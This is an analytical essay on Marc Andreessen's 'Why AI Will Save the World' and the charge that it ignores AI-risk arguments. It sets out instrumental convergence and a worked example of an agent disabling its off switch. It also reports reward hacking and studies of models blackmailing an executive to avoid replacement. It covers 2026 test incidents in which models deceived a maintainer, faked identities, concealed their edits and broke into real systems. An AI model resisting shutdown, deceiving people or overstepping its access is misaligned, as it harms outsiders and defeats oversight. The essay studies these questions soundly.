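# The objection that Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" ignores the case for AI risk

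## What Andreessen's essay says about the danger of AI

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on his firm's website on 6 June 2023. He argues that artificial intelligence will improve almost everything people care about, that the fear of AI killing humanity rests on a confusion about what AI is, and that the movement around that fear has become a cult. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, called it a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Critics soon objected that he had attacked the people who hold this fear without answering their arguments.

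Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, at the University of Illinois, and later cofounded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. His 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World" won him a reputation as a forecaster. He had money in AI when he wrote about it. TIME, citing figures from The Information, reported that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, and that its investments included OpenAI and Character.AI. He has since gained political influence. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that he and his partner Ben Horowitz had put $25 million into a political committee that supports the AI industry. By June he was advising the US president as a member of the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to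 *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an event notice from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The warnings of spring 2023

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry that AI poses such a risk concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Andreessen instead describes "AI alignment" as the term used by people who worry about hate speech, misinformation and other harms to society, and "AI safety" as the term used by people who fear that AI will kill everyone.

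Andreessen's essay came at the end of a spring of public warnings about AI. In March an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 27,000 people signed it, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by his own account had spent twenty years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, thought the letter far too mild. On 29 March TIME published his reply, *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2023). He argued that people usually learn from a mistake and try again, but that a first failure with superhuman intelligence would kill everyone.

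He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and a record of every sale of GPUs, the chips on which developers train these systems. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his lines on the use of force. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would reduce the risk of large training runs.

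Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. In early May he left Google so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers, as the Associated Press reported in *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023). Brown recorded the reasoning he gave at a conference that week. Hinton said that AI has no built-in motives like those that drive humans to find food and stay alive. He worried that someone would sooner or later give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and that such a system would quickly find control a very good subgoal, because control helps with whatever else it is trying to do.

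On 30 May, a week before Andreessen published, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The one-sentence statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The statement concerns only extinction, which is narrower than existential risk, and contains no argument.

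In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded a few weeks after the essay appeared, Andreessen told the technology analyst Ben Thompson why he wrote it. He said the industry has a duty to explain what it is building. He also complained that an anti-AI movement, which he considered unscientific, had produced a "hysterical freakout" that had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals. People could hold whatever opinions they liked, he said, but the demands for new laws had gone so far that he felt he had to respond. Those demands came partly from inside the industry. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged a Senate subcommittee in May to regulate AI.

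### The plan of the essay

Andreessen begins with the benefits of AI. He writes that human intelligence improves nearly every outcome in life, from health and income to the resolution of conflicts, and that AI will augment it. He predicts an endlessly patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and official, faster growth, new medicines and even fewer deaths in war, and he concludes that developing AI is a moral obligation. He attributes the public's fear of AI to a moral panic, a social contagion of the sort that he says every important technology has set off, including electric lighting and radio, though he allows that a panic can contain a legitimate concern. He then considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He accepts only the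 last, and proposes to address it by enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defense. He thinks a sixth risk is the greatest, that China may win global dominance in AI and spread its model of authoritarian control. He would let large companies and startups build AI as fast as they can, but would not allow the large companies a government-protected cartel. He would also keep open-source AI free of regulatory barriers, have governments and industry use AI to strengthen society's defenses, and drive Western AI to global dominance.

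### Baptists and bootleggers

Before he examines the five risks, Andreessen sorts the people who warn about them into "Baptists" and "bootleggers," labels that economists apply to reform movements. The labels come from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society. Bootleggers profited from it because they sold illegal liquor and the ban shut down their legal competitors.

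In the case of AI, Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI poses an existential risk. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved vendors from startups and open-source rivals. He adds that a cynic would count some apparent Baptists as bootleggers, namely those whose universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets pay them to attack AI.

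Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win, and gives banking as an example. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but the big banks turned it to their own purposes and, he writes, are now much larger than before. He says this happens "even when the Baptists are right", so his warning about regulation would apply even if the danger from AI were real.

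At the end of the passage, Andreessen writes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives," and promises to consider the arguments of both groups "on their merits". The section on extinction comes next.

### "Will AI Kill Us All?"

Andreessen starts with stories about dangerous technology. In Greek myth, Prometheus brought fire to mankind and suffered perpetual torture for it. Andreessen reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as a tale about a technology for eternal life that turns on its makers, and newspapers now illustrate their reports on AI with the red-eyed robot from the *Terminator* films. He supposes that such myths evolved to make people think seriously about the risks of new tools, and he concedes that fire can burn down a city. But he objects that the myths leave out the far greater benefits of technology and stir up emotion when people should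 be reasoning.

Andreessen's central claim is that it is "a profound category error" to think AI will decide to kill humanity. A category error ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a weight to the number seven. Andreessen argues that billions of years of evolution have primed humans and other animals to fight for survival, whereas AI did not evolve and is mathematics, code and computers that people build, own, use and control. He calls the idea that it will one day develop a mind of its own, and with it a motive for killing us, "a superstitious handwave". In his view, AI has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

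In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen explained his argument about evolution. He said natural selection works through conflict, so it has wired every human for combat at a deep genetic level. Machine intelligence, he argued, did not evolve that way and contains only what its designers put into it. He accepted that people could use it to do harm.

The essay then turns to the people who fear AI. Andreessen acknowledges that some of them helped to invent the technology and that some say they have studied the subject for decades. He names neither Hinton nor Yudkowsky, but he links to press coverage of Hinton's resignation and to Yudkowsky's article in TIME. In his account, they argue that because nobody can rule out a future catastrophe, society must take precautions now, even ones that may require large-scale violence and death. The measures he attributes to them range from a ban on AI development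 to airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war.

He calls this position unscientific and asks its holders what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He says they mostly leave these questions unanswered, apart from replying that he cannot prove the catastrophe won't happen. Because he finds the position so unscientific and extreme, and because he says its holders are already calling for physical violence, he says he will do what he would not normally do and "question their motives as well".

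Andreessen suggests that one motive for warning about AI is vanity. He recalls J. Robert Oppenheimer's public remorse over helping to build the atomic bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about it: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this reading, a scientist or investor who says his own work could end the world is boasting of its importance without seeming to boast. Andreessen thinks this explains why some people who warn about AI keep building and funding it, and he advises readers to watch what they do and ignore what they say.

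Andreessen also sees money as a motive for warning about AI. He counts AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers among the "bootleggers" because they are paid to be "doomers", and he says readers should treat their statements accordingly.

Andreessen gives the most room to the explanation that "AI risk" has become a cult. California has produced thousands of cults, he says, including the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. Many are harmless and may even give alienated people a home, but others end in violence and death. He says the AI risk cult has attracted fringe characters, some real industry experts and a number of wealthy donors, who until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He uses the cult to explain why believers sound so extreme. In his view, they have whipped themselves into a frenzy and have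 no secret knowledge that would make their extremism logical.

To support the charge, Andreessen cites millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is at hand. This belief has a long history in the West and has often given rise to apocalyptic sects. He quotes Wikipedia's definition and, after each part, adds the matching feature of the AI risk movement in brackets.

| Part of Wikipedia's definition | What Andreessen inserts |
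|---|---|
| The group or movement that holds the belief | "AI risk doomers" |
| The coming transformation of society | The arrival of AI |
| The changed state of things afterwards | AI utopia, dystopia or the end of the world |
| The dramatic events that alone can change the world | AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI |
| The disaster or battle to come | An AI apocalypse, or its prevention |
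| The new, purified world | AI bans |
| The reward of the believers | At the least, recognition that they were right all along |

Andreessen thinks the pattern is so obvious that he is surprised more people do not see it. He grants that cults make good reading and their members good company at dinner, but says their beliefs "should not determine the future of laws and society". He then leaves the question of extinction and turns to hate speech and misinformation.

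## What the critics charged, and what the text shows

Critics responded to the essay within days, and most combined several complaints that could each be true or false independently of the others. They said that Andreessen attacks the motives of people who fear AI, caricatures their fear as a story about robots coming to life, confuses alignment with the policing of speech, and never answers the arguments for existential risk.

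Some of the critics do not expect a catastrophe. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who posted an annotated copy of the essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from the venture capital firm Point Nine, agrees completely with Andreessen's account of the benefits.

### Motives

The first charge, made by Point Nine, is that Andreessen psychoanalyzes people who voice concerns. This is easy to confirm, because he announces that he will question his opponents' motives. Paul Crowley told the journalist Matthew Yglesias that Andreessen's case against extinction risk was "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for answering an argument by speculating about why someone makes it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported the exchange in *AI #15* (2023) and added that Yglesias had already noticed the lack of an actual argument.

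Andreessen links to a Stanford report on the progress and risks of AI as one example of people being paid to attack AI. Jacobs followed the link. He says the report's authors already worked for Stanford, set out to study benefits as well as dangers, and found many benefits along with some causes for concern. He called Andreessen's description "a plain old lie". Calling it a lie presumes intent, which nobody can determine from a link, but the description is wrong.

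Some people who say AI might kill everyone go on building it, which is puzzling, and Andreessen takes it as a sign that they are boasting. *AI #15* lists other explanations, most of them from Daniel Eth. A researcher may think his own work is harmless or even useful for safety. He may believe that the danger is still far off, or that someone will build the technology anyway and he would do it more carefully. Other explanations are less flattering. He may think a superhuman AI would be worth human extinction or, as Mowshowitz added, he may want the money. Andreessen considers none of these explanations, though they all fit the behavior as well as vanity does.

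Andreessen's critics questioned his motives in turn. Jacobs asked whether anyone should believe that a man who stands to become dramatically richer from AI has motives "as pure as the driven snow". A reader commenting on The Free Press's reprint of the essay complained of Andreessen's "immense conflict of interest".

### Robots that come to life

The same reader said that Andreessen "enjoyed knocking down the strawmen he built". The reader argued that something made of math and code can have goals without being alive, and pointed to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Point Nine's retelling, someone instructs a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible. Without safeguards, it turns all available matter into paperclips, including the Earth and the people on it. The AI never comes to life or bears anyone ill will; it kills people as a side effect of pursuing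 a goal that a person gave it.

Andreessen describes a different fear, that machines will set out to kill us. In his opening lines he says that AI is not "killer software and robots that will spring to life" and murder the human race, as in the movies, and he links to a ranking of horror films about killer robots. When he moves on from extinction he refers to "the murder robots", and near the end he says he has explained why AI will not "come to life and kill us". Even when he writes about AI developing a mind of its own, he treats killing as the machine's aim, which it isn't in Bostrom's example.

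Many people do fear the film version of AI risk, in which a machine comes to life, and Andreessen is entitled to answer them, but he attributes that fear to the experts as well. He says the "true believers in killer AI" include people who helped invent the technology, and his link to coverage of Hinton's resignation shows that he has Hinton in mind. Yet Hinton agrees with Andreessen that AI lacks the built-in motives of an evolved animal, and his worry about subgoals does not depend on a machine coming to life. The charge of caricature therefore holds for the best-informed people on the other side, where it matters most.

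Jacobs also complained that Andreessen changes his description of AI to suit his argument. Andreessen first calls AI "a computer program like any other", then describes a tutor with infinite patience and compassion, then treats AI as mere code when he discusses danger. Jacobs called this a bait and switch. He predicted Andreessen would say that a chatbot that had tried to talk a journalist into leaving his wife was a language model processing text, with no feelings or intentions. Andreessen could fairly reply that he means only that the tutor behaves compassionately. But then those who warn about AI can likewise say that a dangerous system need only behave as if it had a goal.

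Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, has made a similar criticism of Andreessen's colleague Martin Casado. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities* (2026), a re-released episode from 2024, he objects that Casado treats AI as a buzzword for statistical models and simulations, and therefore expects only incremental progress and no existential threat. Shapira's remarks there are about Casado's view, not Andreessen's essay, but Andreessen's "math – code – computers" also describes AI by its ingredients.

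### Two uses of the word "alignment"

Andreessen discusses "AI alignment" only after the section on extinction, in the section on hate speech and misinformation. He compares it to the "trust and safety" work of social media companies, which he says began by restricting a few plainly terrible kinds of content and grew into broad censorship. Jacobs objected that the people worried about AI are not the people who want speech codes, and that Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke".

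This objection is only half right, because Andreessen does tell the two groups apart. He says that people concerned with harmful output branched off from the original safety movement and partly took it over, which frustrated the original members. He also reports those members' half-serious proposal to rename their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

Andreessen misuses the word "alignment." People who fear extinction use it, as Point Nine does, for the technical problem at the center of their case. One of Andreessen's links in this passage goes to a page on aligning AI with human values from the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. His question "Whose human values?" is a good one, and would still be good if the technical problem were solved. But it concerns what to ask of a machine. Because he uses "alignment" for the argument about censorship,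 he never addresses whether the machine will do what its makers ask.

The omission is odd given how much power Andreessen expects AI to have. He says AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world" and that the rules for how it operates may matter more than anything ever has. He uses this only to warn about who will write the rules.

### The arguments he left out

The most serious charge is that Andreessen doesn't answer the case for existential risk. Jacobs wrote that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" is no response to the question "Will AI Kill Us All?" He found it telling that Andreessen had no rational reply even to a claim Jacobs himself considers far-fetched. Point Nine quoted Andreessen's statement that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and said Andreessen offered nothing else on the issue itself.

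Andreessen spends about 1,150 words on extinction, roughly a sixth of the essay. By a rough count, they divide like this:

| Subject | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sentence statement of the fear | 15 | 1% |
| Prometheus, Frankenstein, the Terminator and what such stories are for | 215 | 19% |
| AI has no goals because it is not alive | 140 | 12% |
| The fear is not testable | 45 | 4% |
| The people who hold the fear: their demands, motives and cult | 735 | 64% |

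The boundaries are debatable. Two sentences in the last row describe what these people want and why, and a generous reader could count them as discussion of the issue. Even then, nearly three-fifths of the section would be about the people. About 185 words do concern whether the fear is true, though, so Point Nine's count of one sentence is too low.

The nineteen links in the section show a similar balance. A few explain terms, such as Wikipedia's entries on category mistakes and the precautionary principle. Others are to news stories about Hinton and the pause letter, and a blog post about "lunatics" who would risk nuclear war to stop AI. The largest group supports the charge of a cult and includes a Vanity Fair piece on Californian cults, the entry on the mass deaths at Jonestown, a former insider's account of Yudkowsky's research institute, and Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction. Yudkowsky's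 TIME article is the only linked article that argues firsthand that AI is dangerous. Andreessen mentions the airstrikes it proposes but omits Yudkowsky's reason for wanting such drastic measures, that there would be no second try.

Point Nine listed thinkers whom Andreessen presumably had in mind, including Bostrom, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Andreessen names none of the three. He does link to a grant announcement on the website of the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, in the passage about people paid to spread panic.

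Andreessen states only one of his opponents' arguments, that we should take precautions against a catastrophe nobody can rule out. This argument concerns the burden of proof, and he is right that it cannot establish a danger by itself. Mowshowitz's newsletter that week, *AI #15*, happened to quote the philosopher Amanda Askell's rule that you may leave the burden of proof with someone who is trying to convince you of something, as long as you are not trying to convince them that it is false. Andreessen could have followed this rule by only asking for better evidence. But he tells his readers that extinction is among the risks that "are not actually real", so he also has a burden of proof.

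Andreessen's essay does contain arguments, so the charge that it has none is too strong. He rejects the fear because he thinks a machine that isn't alive has no goals, and because the claim can't be tested. He also gives two reasons to reject the proposed remedies even if the danger is real. One is his warning about bootleggers. The other is that a ban would need a world government watching every computer, which he thinks would leave no society worth protecting. *Argument analysis of Andreessen's 'AI Will Save the World' article* describes an event in San Francisco, run by Jamie Joyce of the Society Library, where participants found enough in the essay to add counterarguments to every sentence. The writer of the post had agreed with nearly everything on first reading but came away "deeply unconvinced" on some aspects.

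A narrower version of the objection holds up. Andreessen argues against the conclusion that AI might kill everyone, but he neither states nor answers the main reasons people give for it: that a badly specified goal can be lethal without malice, that control is useful for almost any goal, and that there may be no second chance.

Andreessen promised to consider both groups' arguments on their merits, and he broke that promise by leaving those arguments out. His pages about vanity and cults did not break it, because he never promised to avoid discussing motives. His claim that he would not normally question motives is harder to believe, since, as Jacobs noticed, he had already called the bootleggers "manipulative and venal".

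The one good defense of the omission is that a single argument can refute many others at once, just as one law of physics rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine. If AI could not have goals of any kind, most of the reasoning Andreessen skipped would fail, and his 140 words might be enough. How much the omission matters therefore depends on how good his central argument is.

### The "dial of progress"

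Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #15* that two writers he greatly respects, Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, had just made "remarkably terrible" arguments about AI. Cowen had been responding to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Mowshowitz drafted detailed responses but deleted them after deciding that they missed the point. He called Andreessen's arguments "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author" and promised a theory of what was going on.

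In the follow-up, Mowshowitz called both men's arguments "bizarrely poor" and suggested that they had given up on nuance. On his theory, they believe the public can take in only one message about technology, "more progress" or "less", as if society had a single dial for how freely people may build things, whether AI, power plants or houses. On this view, civilization declines if the dial goes down, and any public talk of extinction pushes it down, whatever the speaker intended.

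The ideal policy would be progress nearly everywhere, with a careful exception for technologies that could kill everyone. But someone who believes in the dial expects the exception to fail in practice, because lawmakers would write rules that favor established companies, slow down useful products and do nothing about the real danger. On this view, the sensible course is to cheer for progress by whatever means work, whether or not each argument is sound. Experts can quietly continue working to reduce the risk.

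Mowshowitz has a lot of sympathy for this. He thinks the single dial partly exists, and he would turn it up on almost any practical question. Yet he asked both men to stop, because only people who care about the details could find a solution that keeps everyone alive. He proposed a bargain in which people worried about AI would campaign harder for housing and energy, and the champions of progress would discuss extinction honestly or not at all.

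Mowshowitz had evidence about Cowen but nothing comparable from Andreessen. In 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups choose to catch Covid early, in isolation. Cowen objected that only very blunt messages get through to the public, and that people would confuse this one with a call to let the virus spread unchecked. With that objection, Cowen came close to stating the theory himself.

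Mowshowitz's readers raised this and other difficulties. One commenter on his Substack thought it likelier that Cowen, and especially Andreessen, were doing "normal motivated reasoning", choosing their conclusion long before they looked at the arguments. Another pointed out that most people want superweapons regulated and don't think of them as progress, so the public can make at least one exception. Others noted that governments had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology in general. Some doubted that Andreessen's arguments needed a special explanation, since they thought he had argued just as badly for cryptocurrency ventures. One asked how the theory could fit a man known as a NIMBY, an opponent of new building near his own home, when housing is supposed to be on the same dial.

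Another weakness of the theory is that it explains Andreessen's argument by his purposes, which is what Andreessen does to his opponents. Mowshowitz is far kinder and credits both men with meaning well. But he had deleted the replies that dealt with the argument itself, so his readers got a reason why a clever man might make it and no demonstration that it was false. The theory also doesn't fit Andreessen's later conduct especially well. A few weeks afterwards, in his interview with Stratechery, he repeated the argument about evolution in more detail, which looks more like belief than tactics.

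## The arguments the essay does make, and how they hold up

### The category-error argument

Andreessen makes his central argument in a few sentences and doesn't set out its steps. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Only living things shaped by evolution have goals.
2. AI is not alive and did not evolve.
3. So AI has no goals.
4. A thing without goals cannot decide to kill us.
5. So AI will not kill us.

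Few people in the dispute would say that AI is alive. But even if the first four lines are true, the fifth doesn't follow, because they show only that AI won't *decide* to kill us. Fire doesn't decide anything either, and Andreessen says it can burn down cities. To conclude that the danger isn't real, he would have to add that a machine can kill only if it intends to, and he gives no reason to think so.

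The claim that only evolved, living things have goals is also doubtful. Evolution explains why animals have goals, but it doesn't follow that nothing else can produce them, just as the evolution of flight in birds doesn't mean that machines can't fly.

The argument depends largely on what "want" means. A person who wants to win at chess usually feels something, such as hope or dread, and also chooses moves that make winning more likely. Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human player, only chooses moves. It searches possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and plays the most promising move. If its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. A toaster can't adapt like this, and heats its coils whether or not there is bread in it.

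Andreessen argues that AI won't decide to kill us because it isn't alive and doesn't want anything. If wanting is a feeling, he may well be right that AI wants nothing, but lifeless machines have been steering toward outcomes for decades. The chess program Stockfish, for example, can beat him without feeling any desire to win. His argument works only if "want" means having a feeling when he says AI wants nothing, and steering toward an outcome when he concludes that AI won't try to kill us.

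A defender could fairly reply that Stockfish has no aims beyond the chess game. It has never tried to keep anyone from cutting its power, because nothing in the program represents a power supply. Perhaps every AI system likewise pursues a narrow job within limits that people set. That may be true of many products, but it is a claim about how particular machines behave, and a definition of life can't settle it.

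### Goals, subgoals and the off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a chess-playing robot to make the opposite point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a robot built only to win at chess would, unless its designers took special care, resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so because it couldn't win games while turned off, and more computing power would help it win more. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

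Nick Bostrom named the two main ideas in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, we can't count on a very intelligent machine to work out that human lives matter. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain subgoals, because these help with almost any goal. The subgoals he listed are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Hinton's worry about control as a subgoal is a version of this second thesis.

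Designers can give a machine a bad goal without meaning to, because it is hard to specify exactly what they want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, assuming that a program that earned points would also finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Bostrom argues that the same mistake could be fatal in a machine more capable than the people trying to correct it.

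A small calculation shows why such a machine might resist correction. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it just does the task, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it can disable the switch and lose only 0.02 points, perhaps because doing so takes time, its expected score is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. An agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no survival instinct or malice and the task is as harmless as making tea. In general, disabling the switch raises the expected score whenever the chance of being switched off is greater than the number of points lost by preventing it.

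The example assumes that the agent chooses by expected score, that it knows about the switch and can reliably disable it, and that its score counts only the task. Disabling the switch would be a bad choice if the agent lost more than 0.08 for touching it, or if it received more than 0.8 for being switched off, although with more than 1 it would do better to get itself switched off. The toy problem is therefore easy to fix, but the builders of a real system would have to anticipate every way in which people might need to interfere with it, and then make sure that training had given the system the scoring they intended.

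It is also unclear whether today's language models choose actions by expected score. They learn from human writing and from practice on tasks. A coding agent might work out that taking over a datacenter would help it finish, and still write the code instead, because training shaped it to write code. Omohundro and Bostrom show that dangerous subgoals make sense for a certain kind of agent, but whether developers are building that kind of agent is an empirical question.

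### Whether builders stay in control

Andreessen's remark that people build, own, use and control AI offers another possible defense, since even if a machine had goals, its owners might still be in charge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in 2023 that people can lose control of what they build. The engineers who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown, he wrote, and the virologists in Wuhan did not want to release a pandemic. The Wuhan example is weak, because nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory. Chernobyl is enough to support his point, although a reactor, unlike the machine in Omohundro's argument, does not work around its operators.

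Some of Patel's readers thought he had misunderstood the point about category errors. One argued that "AI" is a buzzword for programs that run statistical models, and that there is no basis for thinking such programs will far outpace human intelligence, let alone escape control. This reader compared regulating them to regulating lasers in case somebody builds one that can cut through the Earth's core, whereas reactors and viruses can demonstrably do harm. Another reader pointed out that Andreessen promises that AI will augment human intelligence and never says that machines will surpass it.

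This argument is better than the one in the essay, but different from it. Its premise is that nobody has yet shown that the dangerous machine is possible, and new evidence could change that. The essay instead calls the fear a category error, like thinking the number seven has a weight, which no evidence could make true. The better argument also fits awkwardly with the essay's optimism, since Andreessen expects AI to help people cure all diseases and travel between the stars.

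### How models have behaved

By 2025 researchers could test language models as agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

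Andreessen has said that machine intelligence contains only what its designers put into it. Jan Betley and colleagues produced evidence against this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. None of the examples expressed a wish to enslave humans, but the resulting model gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training examples instead included a request for insecure code for a computer security class.

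The results from 2026 involve real people. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave seven models a hacking exercise to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times. The models had open internet access, and their developers' cyber safeguards were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

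In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and the institute concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

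Anthropic found four more incidents in its own hacking exercises, but in these it had told the models they had no internet access when, by mistake, they did. In one, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to get an email address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider. It then published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a real company's database. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

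Here a model pursued money and accounts to win an exercise, and these are the sort of subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But the incidents do not support the more dramatic fears. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, and in some cases the model tried to stop the exercise. One model ended its attack when it identified its targets as real, although it continued in most reruns.

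Critics have some grounds for calling such scenarios contrived. AISI had removed the safeguards, had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs had wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sums up the incident as "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made it possible, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies AI scheming, replied that the same behavior keeps appearing at several developers even though those developers stand to lose billions from it. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reported further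 cases that September.

Mitchell is right about the human decisions. But some of the AISI runs went wrong even when the model had what it needed to solve the task as intended, and asking a model to hack a simulated network doesn't amount to asking it to deceive a stranger. She also traces the behavior to the old problem of machines satisfying the letter of a goal in ways their designers never intended, as happened with CoastRunners. So she does not deny that a lifeless machine can pursue a goal harmfully, and on this she and Hobbhahn both contradict Andreessen.

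Mythos 5 may also have believed the exercise was a simulation, since it often wrote that it was in one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replicating the AISI exercise. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Other developers' models gave similar results. The replications were also simulations, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

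### "What is the testable hypothesis?"

Nobody can test directly whether a superhuman AI would kill everyone, but people can test smaller claims that make up the case for AI risk. One is that developers will build machines able to carry out long, complicated projects without help. Another is that training will sometimes produce goals the designers did not intend. A third is that capable systems will seek resources or resist correction when that helps them. Scientists study all-out nuclear war in a similar way, by researching blast, fallout and the cooling effect of soot and combining what they learn.

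People who warned about AI could have given Andreessen this answer in June 2023, and could have cited CoastRunners as an example of unintended goals. But they had little evidence on whether language models would seek resources or resist control, and to that extent his complaint was fair. Since then researchers have run tests that could have come out either way, and some results were reassuring. The evaluation nonprofit METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had caught many cases of cheating, but had also helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet and found no other incidents as severe.

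Andreessen's question also applies to his own position. If he means that AI will never feel a desire, it is hard to imagine what could prove him wrong. If he means that AI will never pursue a goal its makers did not intend, the AISI incident is a counterexample.

### "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?"

This was his best question in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at both. In May, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers routinely test whether models have dangerous capabilities and are inclined to use them. But the leading companies had not yet published the levels of capability at which they would add safeguards or stop.

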